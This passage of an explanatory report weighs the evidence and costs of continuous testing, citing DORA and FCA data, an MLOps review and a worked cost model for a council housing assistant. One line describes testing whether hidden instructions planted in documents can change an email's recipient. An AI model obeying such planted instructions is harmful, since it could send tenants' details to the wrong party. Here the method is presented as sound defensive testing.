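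The first two results are from DORA's *Accelerate* (2019), which also found no evidence that formal outside approval reduced the share of changes that failed. The third is from DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2021* (2021). For DORA, security work throughout development includes automated security tests, security reviews of major features and early involvement of security staff. None of these outcomes directly measures money saved or harm prevented.

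The pattern was less consistent for automated security tests alone. In 2019, 15% of low performers used them, compared with 28% of medium, 25% of high and 31% of elite performers.

*Implementing Technology Change* (2021), a report by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, relied more on company records. It analysed more than a million changes that financial firms made to their live systems in 2019. About 1.6% of all changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8% of major ones. Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases had fewer problems. Approval boards passed over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected no changes all year.

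A board that approves everything may be useless, or its existence may deter teams from submitting poor work. The FCA also found fewer incidents at firms whose arrangements for governing change were more than a year old, so its data do not support abolishing oversight. DORA doesn't recommend that either. Its *Streamlining change approval* advises teams to check each change through peer review and automated tests, and to leave boards the larger decisions, such as whether to accept a business risk in order to launch sooner. In the housing project, a fellow developer would approve a new line in the assistant's instructions, and the head of housing would decide whether to open the email tool to every tenant.

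### Why the surveys can't show cause

Organisations that use outside boards may have had more problems to begin with. Suppose 100 teams maintain old, fragile systems and 100 work on modern ones. Of the first group, 40% are low performers, compared with 10% of the second, and boards make no difference to either. If 80 of the teams with old systems have boards but only 20 of those with modern systems do, the totals look like this:

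| | Old systems | Modern systems | Low performers in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 teams with a board | 32 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 34% |
| 100 teams without one | 8 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 16% |

In this example, teams with boards are about twice as likely to be low performers, even though the boards have no effect. The example is realistic because the FCA found that firms with more old technology had more failed changes and used DevOps less.

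Poor performance can also lead to an approval board, since DORA notes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals. Culture is another possible explanation. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2022* (2022) found that culture was the best predictor of an organisation's security practices. High-trust, low-blame organisations were 1.6 times more likely to have above-average adoption of these practices, but they may also meet their goals for other reasons. And someone who reports both the practice and the result may rate both highly out of pride in the team.

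A large company could test whether continuous testing reduces costs and incidents by choosing at random which teams start it this year and which start next year, then comparing the two groups.

### Evidence from AI projects

Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed research on how teams build monitoring, record-keeping and approval gates into machine-learning systems. They screened more than 2,000 records from databases, followed up citations and recent conference papers, and kept 44 studies. Those studies mostly measured whether a tool works or whether people use it:

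- A system for detecting phishing noticed a change in its incoming data within 18 seconds, while handling 2,300 requests a second with a delay of about 50 milliseconds.
- In 85 open-source projects that used tools for fairness, privacy or explaining a model's output, developers mostly logged ordinary training and performance figures. They rarely logged fairness results.
- Across 53,925 open-source projects, simple tools for tracking experiments were much more common than tools for monitoring a model after release.

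Many of the studies presented designs or prototypes, and few followed a system through long-term use. Nirujan and colleagues describe no comparison between similar projects with and without continuous assurance. They call for long-term research on how reliable it is and what it costs to maintain.

A comparison might exist outside the review, which looked for ways to put assurance into practice rather than for evidence of savings. The two reviewers also often disagreed about which papers qualified. Their agreement score at the full-text stage was 0.28, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

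Individual cases can't fill this gap. Anthropic tested early versions of Claude Opus 4 and found that a dataset was missing from the model's training, but nobody knows when it would have found the fault otherwise, or what the delay would have cost.

### What continuous testing costs

Suppose five developers work on the housing assistant for six two-week sprints, or 300 person-days. The table shows the estimated extra work of testing throughout development, on top of the full pre-launch test that the council needs anyway. The figures are invented and assume a 7.5-hour working day.

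| Extra work | Assumption | Person-days |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Two people for one day each sprint | 12 |
| Waiting for the fast tests | Ten changes a day, with five minutes lost on each | 7 |
| Updating the tests | One day each sprint | 6 |
| False alarms | One a night, at half an hour each | 4 |
| Expert marking | The lawyer checks 200 answers each sprint | 3 |
| Total | | 32 |

The total is about 11% of the developers' time. The Team Software Process's time records, weekly meetings and planning took up a similar share, roughly 10% of working time, and each group of four to six teams also needed a coach.

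Compute is a small part of the council's bill. If each test answer costs 2p, running the 200 eviction questions five times costs £20 a night, or £1,200 over the six sprints. But the lawyer would need almost 17 hours to mark those 1,000 answers at a minute each, so software has to mark most of them. Compute matters more for agents that work for hours on each test task, and for AI companies that monitor their models continuously.

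False alarms also have a cost that the table leaves out. Nirujan and colleagues report that repeated alerts with no clear action can lead staff to ignore the monitoring or switch it off. The team would then be paying for tests that nobody acts on. Expert review has a similar problem, because reviewers tire and may disagree about what counts as an acceptable answer.

Early testing also wastes some work. If the council drops the email tool after alpha, it loses the tests written for that tool. It can limit the loss by testing a prototype only on the question that will decide whether to keep it. A tester needs an afternoon and a few planted documents to find out whether a hidden instruction can change the recipient of an email. The lawyer can wait to write her 300 held-out questions until the council has decided to continue.

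### When does it pay?

Continuous testing saves money if:

p × D + s > C

Here C is the extra cost of continuous testing, s is what the team saves on small faults, D is the added cost of finding a serious design flaw late, and p is the probability that continuous testing catches such a flaw when the team would otherwise have found it late.

Early testing saves little time on small faults. The council's testers raised 72 findings in six sprints. If each takes 16 minutes to fix late instead of 10 minutes early, as coding errors did in the study of 171 projects, early testing saves about seven hours, or one person-day. Almost all the benefit must then come from finding design flaws early. If repeating the full test suite and the pilot takes 60 person-days, p must be above (32 − 1)/60, or about 52%. Considering staff time alone, the council might reasonably decide that testing throughout is not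 worth it.

Including harm changes the result. At £400 per person-day, the extra testing costs £12,800 and the repeated work £24,000. Suppose the flaw would otherwise be found only after launch, through a leak of tenants' details that costs £52,000. D is then £76,000, and p has to be only about 17% for the extra testing to break even.

A system's expected lifetime matters as well. Boehm and Basili estimated that highly dependable software costs about 50% more to develop, per instruction, than software of low dependability. Maintaining the less dependable kind then costs about 50% more per instruction than developing it did, while maintaining the dependable kind costs about 15% less. They assumed that development typically accounts for 30% of a system's lifetime cost and maintenance for 70%. Setting the cost of developing an instruction of the less dependable kind at 1, the weighted costs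 are:

- low dependability: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.35
- high dependability: 1.5 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.85) = 1.34

If software is used for long enough, making it dependable therefore adds nothing to its total cost, even without counting the damage from failures. The council would not recover the extra cost on a tool it used for only three months. These estimates are for conventional software, and an AI product may need more maintenance because its supplier keeps changing the model.

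The case for testing from the start is strongest when a mistake would be hard to undo. Examples include agents that can send messages, spend money or change records; systems that affect people's homes, health or benefits; and long training runs that a company can't afford to repeat. Products whose parts depend heavily on one another are another example, because a late change to one part invalidates more of the earlier test results.

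Light checks are enough for a short-lived tool that handles no personal data, can't act without a person's approval and is easy to switch off. For example, if council staff use a model to suggest titles for internal newsletters, a developer could spend an hour considering what might go wrong, run 20 typical requests after each change and ask staff to report bad suggestions. The council should review these checks as soon as someone proposes to connect the tool to tenants' records or let it publish by itself.
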